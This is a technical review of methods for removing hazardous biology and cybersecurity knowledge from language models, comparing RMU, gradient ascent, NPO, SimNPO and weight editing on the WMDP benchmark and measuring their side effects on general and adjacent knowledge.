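# Side effects of weight editing and fine-tuning when removing hazardous knowledge from language models

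## Hazardous-knowledge removal and the ways its side effects are measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some specified knowledge but otherwise works as before. The idea grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. More recently, it has been applied to large language models, neural networks that absorb a great deal of science while learning to predict text. Some of that science could help a person make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a computer network, so researchers have tried to remove it from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Changing the weights can also unintentionally harm the model's general ability, its fluency, and its harmless knowledge of the same field. Two families of methods remove knowledge in quite different ways, and the size and kind of harm may depend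 on which one a developer picks.

### Why take knowledge out of the weights

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights, and attackers reach it with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning because a jailbroken model cannot supply knowledge that its weights no longer hold. Developers could instead filter the training data, but an attacker who can fine-tune the finished model may put the material back.

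The case for removing hazardous knowledge looks strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), these models largely lack the safeguards that a company can place around a model on its own servers. But unlearning is also weakest for open-weight models. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on texts about hacking, its accuracy on hacking questions recovered. They claimed protection mainly for models that users reach through a company's interface.

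Much of the hazardous knowledge also has good uses. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the example of software vulnerabilities. They write that defenders need the details as much as attackers do, and that a model without this knowledge may fail to spot the same flaws elsewhere. One workaround is to give vetted virologists and security staff the original model and everyone else the unlearned one, but a biology student using the public model would still be affected by any damage from the removal.

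An unlearning method uses a forget set, which holds the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which holds text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind their test questions, and the retain set from general biology papers, leaving out any that contained keywords from the hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "firmware extraction", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive cybersecurity content, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They built the retain set from searches for topics such as databases and operating systems. Neither set includes the test questions, because the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a sample of it.

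### Two ways to change a matrix

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long vector of numbers for each token through a few dozen layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block widens the vector and applies a nonlinear function. A final matrix, the down-projection, then shrinks the result to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream.

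The down-projection matrix *W* takes a vector *x* for each token, called the key, and produces the block's output *Wx*. Adding a change Δ to the matrix turns the output into *Wx* + Δ*x*, so an engineer who knows the keys can calculate exactly how the change affects the output for each key. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) point out in *GROM* that this control holds only where the output goes straight into the residual stream or the scores for the next token. The widening matrices feed a nonlinearity, which distorts the shift Δ*x*. This is one reason editors favour the down-projection. The other is evidence that MLP blocks store facts.

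A toy example shows how the two families differ. Suppose *W* has a single row, (2, 3). A retained text produces the key (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. A forget text produces the key (0.6, 0.8), which gives an output of 3.6. The goal is to reduce the forget text's output to 0 while keeping the retained text's output at 2.

Weight editing solves for the change Δ directly. The retained output stays at 2 only if the first entry of Δ is zero. The second entry *p* must then satisfy 0.8*p* = −3.6, so *p* = −4.5 and the new matrix is (2, −1.5). The requirement that Δ give zero on every retained key is called a null-space constraint. Many editing methods use a softer version, which penalises changes to the outputs for retained keys without forbidding them.

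Fine-tuning removes knowledge in many small steps. Suppose the loss is the squared forget output plus the squared difference between the retained output and 2, and each step subtracts 0.05 times the gradient from the matrix. After 11 steps, the forget output is about 1.4, but the retained output has fallen to 1.1. After 100 steps, they are 0.03 and 1.97. The drop in the retained output is temporary in this example, but stopping at step 11 would leave it damaged and the removal incomplete.

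Fine-tuning and editing reach the same matrix in this small linear problem, but they may not in a real model. A fine-tuning loss usually depends on several matrices through nonlinear layers, so no formula gives its minimum, and the result varies with the step size, the number of steps and the weight on the retain term. Li and colleagues tried 150, 300 and 500 updates for their method, RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts toward a fixed random direction. Editing has its own settings but avoids this search over training schedules. It is also faster. On an eight-billion-parameter model, Batorski and colleagues report 0.2 minutes for one edit, compared with 20 to 24 minutes for six fine-tuning methods. However, the editing equation accounts only for the edited layer's output, not for how later layers use it.

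A third text, harmless but near the target, has the key (0.8, 0.6). Both procedures reduce its output from 3.4 to 0.7, and neither used it in computing the edit. Adding its key to the null-space constraint would rule out any edit at all, because this key and the retained key together span both dimensions. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits, but the same kind of conflict remains. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that in actual models, the closer a retained sample was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer to it changed after unlearning.

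### The WMDP questions

Most of the evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, a count still given on the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark*, and some early results come from that version. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

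The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge. Its questions cover precursors to the dangerous material, components of it, and closely related topics. For instance, questions about published work on enhancing pathogens stand in for the ability to develop new ones. To check this proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works in biology, but they ran no such check for the other two fields.

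The three parts test different things. The biology questions cover topics such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons, and mostly test recall. In the cybersecurity part, about 880 questions involve reading assembly code, program functions or network packets, which is closer to a skill and overlaps with ordinary programming. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

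They did much of their work on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and later researchers have kept using it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that the published baselines report results on Zephyr, so researchers who test a new method on it can copy those numbers. Open models have since advanced. The table compares Zephyr with four models from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) and with the best chemistry score in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

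| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Chemistry (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | Li and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 61.4 | 73.3 | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 69.0 | 65.9 | Meta |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 63.6 | 64.6 | Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 78.2 | Reflection AI |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For Zephyr, the evaluators took whichever of the letters A to D the model scored as the most likely next token. Meta's models and gpt-oss-120b wrote out their answers, and gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length first. But Reflection AI also used the letter method, and its open models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on chemistry, compared with Zephyr's 45.8%, so the gap is mostly real. The gap matters for unlearning because a newer model's score has further to fall before it reaches chance.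 In biology, Zephyr starts 38.7 points above chance and gpt-oss-120b starts 61.3 points above. Results on Zephyr therefore can't show whether a method that has few side effects over the smaller drop would also have few over the larger one.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of general capability is MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *ICCU* (2026) describes it as having roughly 14,000 questions. Chance is again 25%, and Zephyr scores 58.1%. Such a broad average detects widespread damage but barely changes when the damage is narrow. For example, virology accounts for 166 of the questions. If unlearning reduced Zephyr's virology score from 52.4% to chance and affected nothing else, the MMLU average would drop by about a third of a percentage point.

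MMLU also never requires the model to write a sentence, so fluency has to be measured separately. In MT-Bench, a second language model, usually GPT-4, grades the model's replies in multi-turn conversations on a scale up to 10. The unmodified Zephyr scores 7.33. After Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method from image classification, Zephyr was useless as a chat assistant and scored only 1.43 on MT-Bench, but its MMLU score of 51.2% suggested that it was only somewhat weakened.

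Perplexity is a cheaper check. It measures how badly a model predicts a given text, by averaging the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it and taking the exponential:

PPL = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) )

where *T* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so that 1 means no change. The measure needs no judge and works on any text, but it has a blind spot: the model always predicts from the true preceding words and never from its own, so errors that build up as it writes do not show. Nor does worse prediction prove lost knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tested the link for one model and one method, with questions drawn from three groups of encyclopedia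 passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, in the same order as the rise in perplexity. That is encouraging, for a single configuration.

Some researchers examine the text a model generates, using either a judge model or an overlap score such as ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's answers before and after the knowledge is removed. Overlap is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words lowers the score.

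Adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge from the same field as the forget set, is the hardest of the three to measure well. Evaluations commonly use the nearest MMLU subjects, which are college biology and virology for a biology target, and college computer science and computer security for a cyber target. These tests are small. Computer security, for example, has 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and a difference of four or five points between two methods means little unless it recurs across models.

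These tests are also rather undemanding in form, and two newer designs are harder. *RA²* (2026) starts from a harmless MMLU question, such as what a keloid is, and rewrites one answer option so that the prompt touches on the forget domain while the right answer stays the same. This exposes a model that fails merely because a suspicious term appears. Other tests use open questions, which the model must answer in its own words. The BioTIER benchmark, which Reflection AI ran on its models, includes 144 benign biology prompts, but a reply passes if it addresses the request at all, even wrongly. This scoring rule is suitable for detecting excessive refusals, but it would miss a model that had become confused about biology.

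A weight change close to zero scores well on all these measures because it harms almost nothing, but it also removes almost no hazardous knowledge. A damage figure therefore means little without the removal strength, which is the drop in target accuracy as a fraction of the gap between the original accuracy and chance. A fair ranking of methods has to correct for differences in removal strength.

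## Representation misdirection on WMDP

In 2024, Li and colleagues released the WMDP questions along with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing the knowledge the questions test. The three models in the experiment are now several generations old, but it still matters because later researchers measure their methods against RMU, and because it showed how a model can keep its general ability and still lose harmless knowledge close to the target. The scores below come from the final version of the paper; the first version describes a different method, CUT, with different scores.

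### Two losses on one layer

RMU is a form of fine-tuning, but its loss ignores the words the model produces. It looks only at the activations at one chosen layer *l*, meaning the vectors that leave that layer, one for each token. Before training, RMU draws a vector *u* with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and keeps it fixed from then on. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text toward *c* times *u*, where the coefficient *c* sets the length of the target:

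L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*_new − *cu*‖²

The retain loss holds the activations on harmless text at their old values, which a frozen copy of the original model supplies:

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖²

Training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain, where α is the weight on the retain loss. Each step uses a batch of forget texts and a batch from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The steps alternate between biology and cybersecurity to remove knowledge of both fields at once.

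Training changes only the MLP blocks in layer *l* and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, so 29 of the model's 32 layers stay unchanged. Training also uses less memory because it doesn't need to run the layers after layer 7.

The Zephyr experiments use *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200. An activation of length zero would be 6.5 away from the target, giving a forget loss of about 42. A retained activation that drifts by just 0.19 adds about the same amount (1,200 × 0.19² ≈ 43). The loss therefore heavily penalizes even small movements on text that resembles Wikipedia, but it does not directly limit movement on other text.

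### Why the later layers fail

If training succeeds, every token of a hazardous text leaves layer 7 as nearly the same vector. The later layers work as well as before, but their input contains almost no information about the question. Dang, Pham and colleagues explain this effect in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024). They write each activation as the shared vector *cu* plus a small error ε, and approximate the rest of the network as linear near *cu*. The next-token scores are then the sum of a large term that is the same for every hazardous text and a small term that depends on ε. Only the small term can carry information about the question, so the model answers wrongly or produces nonsense.

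To check this, they had Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the top score at every token. After RMU, the top scores were lower and varied less, which is consistent with the model being less confident in its next word.

The length of the target matters too. In models like Zephyr, each block rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 1 and RMU adds a part of length 6.5 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the useful part is only about 15% of the vector's length. CUT steered activations toward those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from the increase in length, not the direction. A random vector of the same length worked equally well and was simpler.

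The direction can still influence side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that replacing the random vector with one that represents truthfulness raised the model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the model unlearned the WMDP material. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tested a variant of RMU that moves some coordinates of the activation more than others. MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.1% when the direction vector had a random mix of +1 and −1 entries, but fell to 28.8% when every entry was +1. WMDP accuracy was near chance in both cases. They give one score per variant, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference.

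### The results on three models

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with losses that train the model to answer randomly there and behave normally elsewhere. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on forget texts but stay close to them on retain texts. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) directly shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, so it's closer to weight editing than to fine-tuning. Because all three did poorly on Zephyr, the team ran only RMU on the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

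| Model and method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
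| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

On Zephyr, RMU's removal strength was 84% in biology and 83% in cybersecurity, and the model's MMLU score fell by one point. SCRUB's removal strength was 51% and 25%, and the MMLU score fell by seven points. RMU's results on the larger models were similar to those on Zephyr, with removal strengths between 79% and 89% and MMLU losses of one or two points. The small drops in MT-Bench scores show that the models can still hold ordinary conversations, but MT-Bench doesn't measure how they write about the forgotten topics.

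RMU's Zephyr scores have replicated well. Dang and colleagues reran RMU and got 28.8% in biology, 28.8% in cybersecurity and 56.8% on MMLU, and Chen and colleagues got 28.8%, 28.0% and 56.9%.

The comparison with the older methods is weaker evidence because SCRUB and SSD both come from image classification, and SCRUB is known to do badly when given only a sample of the material to forget, as it was here. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, offer a fairer test for cybersecurity, comparing RMU's published scores with their own runs of five newer fine-tuning methods on Zephyr. Their results show that RMU's advantage in general capability was not due only to weak baselines. One of the five methods kept MMLU as high as RMU did, at 57.2%, but left cybersecurity accuracy at 36.6%. Another lowered cybersecurity accuracy further than RMU did, to 26.2%,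 but its MMLU score fell to 48.6%.

### Layer and coefficient

These good scores depend on settings that researchers have to search for. Li and colleagues used layer 7 and a coefficient of 6.5 for Zephyr, layer 15 and a coefficient of 300 for Yi, and layer 7 and a coefficient of 300 for Mixtral. *REVS* (2024) describes tuning RMU to remove email addresses and social security numbers from two other models. The best coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 1,000, and the best values of α from 1 to 1,000.

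Dang and colleagues found one cause of this sensitivity. With the coefficient fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr at layers 3 to 10 but failed from layer 11 onward. Activation norms grow with depth. In the early layers they start below 6.5, and training raises them toward the target. In the later layers they already exceed 6.5, and the forget loss never converged. Raising the coefficient strengthens the removal but also lowers MMLU scores.

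Adaptive RMU modifies RMU by setting the target vector's length to a multiple of each forget text's original activation length, usually five times. At layer 7 of Zephyr, this reduced WMDP accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 55.0%. Removal was stronger than in the paper's own run of RMU, but MMLU was 1.8 points lower. Adaptive RMU also worked at many later layers where RMU had failed.

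Adaptive RMU still requires a search over layers. On Mistral-7B, applying it at either layer 7 or layer 11 brought the WMDP scores to within three points of chance, but MMLU fell from 58.7% to 55.7% at layer 7 and to 35.1% at layer 11. On Yi-6B, biology accuracy fell to 26.1% at layer 7 but stayed at 63.3% at layer 8. Measurements of RMU's side effects are therefore specific to one model and one set of settings, and a poor choice of layer can do more harm than the choice between two methods.

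### Damage next to the target

The MMLU averages hide RMU's main side effect. Li and colleagues also reported the four MMLU subjects closest to their targets:

| Model and method | College biology (%) | Virology (%) | College computer science (%) | Computer security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 68.1 → 54.2 | 52.4 → 37.4 | 50.0 → 43.0 | 65.0 → 53.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 68.1 → 53.5 | 52.4 → 40.3 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 65.0 → 62.0 |
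| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 68.1 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 38.0 | 50.0 → 35.0 | 65.0 → 52.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU mostly preserved scores in college biology and college computer science, but not in introductory virology. Zephyr lost 97% of its margin over chance on the harmless virology test, compared with 84% on the hazardous biology questions that RMU targeted. Yi also lost a larger share in virology, where its score ended slightly below chance. Mixtral kept more than a third of its virology margin. Computer security scores fell less, losing between 40% and 64% of the margin. These tests are small, but losses of 16 to 38 points on all three models are much larger than the noise.

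The older methods did damage across biology, while RMU's damage was concentrated in subjects close to the target. SCRUB and SSD lowered Zephyr's score by more points in college biology than in virology, and LLMU lowered it by about the same amount in both. On Zephyr, virology and computer security alone account for nearly half of RMU's one-point drop on MMLU.

### The choice of a generic retain set

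Li and colleagues used Wikitext as the retain set instead of the subject-specific sets they had built, because RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts. When the texts were similar, the retain loss tended to restore knowledge that the forget loss had just removed. They acknowledged that Wikitext does not specify exactly which biology knowledge RMU should preserve. They published the unused sets and encouraged others to try them.

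Dang and colleagues ran Adaptive RMU on Zephyr with the subject-specific sets at each of 29 layers. Biology accuracy stayed at 62% or higher at 26 of them. It fell near chance only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU also fell to about 30%. They blamed these poor results on overlap between the retain and forget texts. On average, 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of word pairs in the biology retain texts also occurred in the forget texts, and the shares for cybersecurity were 27.5% and 12.3%.

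Chen and colleagues found a milder effect with ordinary RMU, but it still performed worse than with Wikitext. Biology accuracy fell only to 48.5% and cybersecurity to 41.1%, while MMLU dropped to 51.9%. The two losses pulled similar activations in opposite directions, so the model forgot less hazardous knowledge and lost more general knowledge. Their own variant, which concentrates the change on coordinates that are more active on forget texts, did better, averaging 37.7% over the two hazardous fields and scoring 52.5% on MMLU, though this was still far from its performance with Wikitext.

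Neither team reported separate results for virology or computer security, so it is unclear whether the subject-specific sets protect adjacent knowledge. This is doubtful for virology, because the keyword filter excluded it, along with other topics, from the biology retain set. That set probably contains little of the knowledge that RMU destroyed.

A controlled experiment suggests that better retain data would not be enough. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people. They then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them, with those people's majors in the retain set. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% (guessing gives 12.5%), even after they tuned RMU's layer and other settings.

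They attribute the loss to RMU collapsing all forget activations to a single vector. Questions about a person's major and occupation both contain the person's name, so it is hard to map the occupation questions to that vector without affecting the questions about majors. Their own fine-tuning method, PINT, only requires that the activations can't be used to predict the next word of the forgotten text. It removed the occupations about as well and kept the majors at 97%. The facts in this test overlap more than virology and bioweapons research do, so the size of the loss may not carry over. But the test shows that RMU can destroy a related fact even when the retain set explicitly protects it, and that fine-tuning can avoid this.

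### Chemistry and other whole subjects

Li and colleagues did not remove chemistry knowledge because they feared that doing so would harm general ability, but they did not test this experimentally. They also released no chemistry forget set, so later researchers have mostly left chemistry out too. The hazardous chemistry questions were still a useful check on how far the removal spread. After RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy on these questions stayed at 45.8% for Zephyr and fell by 3.2 points for Yi and 0.5 for Mixtral.

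The WMDP Benchmark removes hazardous knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, but describes biology as the better candidate because some of that biology, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, has little defensive use.

Their trials on ordinary academic subjects give an idea of how removing a broader field can harm related knowledge. They used RMU to remove law, economics or physics from Zephyr, then tested a closely related subject that it should have kept. Removing law lowered the law score from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%. Economics was easier to separate from econometrics, which lost only 4.4 points while economics dropped from 60.2% to 27.3%. Removing physics took 5.4 points off mathematics, which had started at just 34.6%.

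Dang and colleagues found much wider damage when they applied Adaptive RMU to the same three subjects. At layer 7, accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. The same method at the same layer had lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy by only about three points when the targets were hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

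## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization on hazardous knowledge

Fine-tuning methods that work on the model's output are more common than RMU. They train the model until it is unlikely to produce the forget text. The simplest, gradient ascent, tends to ruin the whole model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a weight that shrinks the updates as the text becomes less likely. On WMDP, both have done worse than RMU, partly because of their losses and partly because of how researchers set them up.

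### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. Ordinary training minimises the loss −log π(*y*|*x*). Gradient ascent maximises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = average over forget texts of log π(*y*|*x*)

As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The gradient ascent loss therefore has no minimum, so training never converges.

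The updates also don't shrink as training continues. For each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, its log-probability changes with its score at the rate 1 − *p*. In ordinary training, *p* rises toward 1, so this rate falls toward zero and learning slows. In gradient ascent, *p* falls toward 0, so the rate grows, from 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 to 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore makes its largest updates on text to which the model already assigns a low probability, and these updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else.

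Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns the whole set, then has to forget part of it. When they removed 1% of the data, the model was closest at the sixth gradient step to one that had never seen those answers, and then moved rapidly away. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right time to stop varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

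### How NPO slows the updates

NPO comes from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse half of each pair and puts the forget text there. Let *r* be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO = average over forget texts of (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. Since *r*^β is never negative, the loss can't fall below zero.

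The gradient follows from the chain rule. The gradient of log(1 + *r*^β) is the gradient of *r*^β divided by 1 + *r*^β. The original model is fixed, so the gradient of *r*^β is β*r*^β ∇log π(*y*|*x*). The two factors of β cancel, which leaves

∇L_NPO = average over forget texts of *W* ∇log π(*y*|*x*), with *W* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

The NPO gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight *W* for each text. At the start *r* = 1 and *W* = 1, so the two methods take the same first step. As the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model, *W* falls toward zero. If β is very small, *W* stays near 1 for much longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

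Passages in WMDP experiments are usually about 512 tokens long. If β = 0.1 and training has made every token in a 512-token passage 10% less likely, then *r* = 0.9^512, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, and *r*^0.1 is about 0.0045. The weight is 2 × 0.0045 / 1.0045, or roughly 0.009, so NPO's updates are less than 1% as strong as those of gradient ascent, even though a token whose probability has fallen from 50% to 45% is hardly forgotten. For a 20-token answer like those in TOFU, the same 10% drop would leave the weight at 0.90. A value of β that suits short answers can therefore nearly stop NPO from unlearning research papers.

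The weight also reduces how far the model drifts over a long run. If each full-strength step lowers a text's log-probability by 1, gradient ascent lowers it by 50 in 50 steps and by 100 in 100 steps. NPO with β = 0.1 takes about 760 steps to lower it by 50 and about 110,000 to lower it by 100. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

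However, the weight gives no protection at the start of training. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured it on TOFU and found that most values were close to 1 during the first pass through the data. During that pass, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent and can already do damage.

### SimNPO, gradient difference and the retain term

Fan and colleagues proposed a variant, SimNPO, that drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for length. Let |*y*| be the number of tokens in the text and *q* = π(*y*|*x*)^(1/|*y*|), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In its basic form, the loss and the weight on the ascent gradient are

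L_SimNPO = average over forget texts of (2/β) log(1 + *q*^β)

*W*′ = (1/|*y*|) × 2*q*^β / (1 + *q*^β)

With β = 1, a fall in *q* from 0.5 to 0.45 lowers the second factor only from 0.67 to 0.62. SimNPO therefore keeps changing the model where NPO would nearly have stopped, and slows down only when the tokens are unlikely in absolute terms. It would probably remove more of the knowledge in long documents than NPO does, but also do more damage.

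Any of these losses can include a retain term. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight λ, to the gradient ascent loss. The added term counteracts updates that make the retain texts less likely. A common alternative is a KL term, which penalises the model for predicting differently from the original model on retain texts.

Adding a retain term doesn't give gradient ascent a minimum, because the ascent part of the loss can keep falling without limit, even though the retain part can't go below zero. On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues found that predictions on retained examples still drifted away under gradient ascent with a retain loss, but settled under NPO with the same loss. When they raised the weight of the retain term in NPO from 0 to 2 on TOFU, the model kept more of its other knowledge and also forgot better. Raising the weight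 from 2 to 5 made the model keep still more but forget less.

### Three comparisons on Zephyr-7B

Zhang and colleagues did not test NPO on WMDP, so the evidence there comes from later researchers. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared all the losses on Zephyr-7B, with separate runs for biology and cybersecurity. They changed the same layers as RMU does, tried several settings for each method and reported the best. The method rows below, including the one for RMU, come from their own runs. The starting scores match those Li and colleagues published.

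| Method | Retain data | Biology (%) | MMLU after biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU after cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | yes | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | yes | 62.8 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 59.8 |
| NPO + KL | yes | 63.2 | 57.7 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | no | 25.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| Gradient ascent | no | 24.7 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 48.8 |
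| NPO | no | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | no | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |

In biology, gradient ascent alone reduced accuracy on both hazardous and general knowledge to chance. NPO alone had a removal strength of only 3%, compared with 82% for RMU with retain data. SimNPO's removal strength was 95%, but it lowered MMLU by nearly 11 points. These results fit the weights derived above, although gradient ascent also ran at six times NPO's learning rate, so the loss was not the only difference between the two.

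RMU also collapsed without the retain data, so its good scores depend on the retain set as much as on its treatment of the forget set. Adding the retain data stopped gradient ascent from damaging the model, but it then removed little of the hazardous knowledge. Yang and colleagues show only one strength of the KL term for each method, and a weaker one might have given intermediate results.

The number of passes through the data matters just as much. On cybersecurity, one pass of SimNPO left accuracy at 34.2% and MMLU at 54.3%, as shown in the table. A second pass lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 25.5% but ruined the model's general ability, cutting MMLU to 28.8%. In biology, two passes worked better, because after one the model still knew most of the material, with accuracy at 54.1%. The better setting for one field therefore does not suit the other.

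Two other studies from 2026 add a retain loss. In their comparison with RMU's published cybersecurity scores, Tang and Khanna list tuned settings for the baselines on two other benchmarks but none for WMDP. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, chose settings for gradient ascent and NPO by grid search, with entries from the public database Wikidata as the retain set. They tested the published RMU model without retraining it.

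| Method | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Origin of the row | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 58.1 | copied | Tang and Khanna |
| Gradient difference | 26.2 | 48.6 | own run | Tang and Khanna |
| NPO | 33.1 | 53.1 | own run | Tang and Khanna |
| SimNPO | 28.9 | 52.6 | own run | Tang and Khanna |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | copied | Tang and Khanna |
| Original | 42.9 | 55.2 | own test | Pan and Wang |
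| Gradient difference | 26.7 | 23.2 | own run, grid search | Pan and Wang |
| NPO with retain loss | 26.6 | 23.2 | own run, grid search | Pan and Wang |
| RMU | 31.6 | 54.3 | published model, own test | Pan and Wang |

In Tang and Khanna's runs, NPO had a removal strength of 57% and lowered MMLU by five points. Gradient difference reached 94% and lowered MMLU by 9.5 points. SimNPO's removal strength was close to RMU's (79% against 83%), but it lowered MMLU by 5.5 points, compared with one point for RMU.

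Pan and Wang report very different results for NPO. In their tests, it reduced Zephyr's MMLU accuracy to chance when removing either biology or cybersecurity knowledge, with or without a retain loss. On Llama-3-8B, a newer model, removing biology knowledge using NPO with a retain loss lowered MMLU from 57.4% to 30.0%. A grid search can usually find a setting that does less damage, so they probably chose the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge and accepted the damage.

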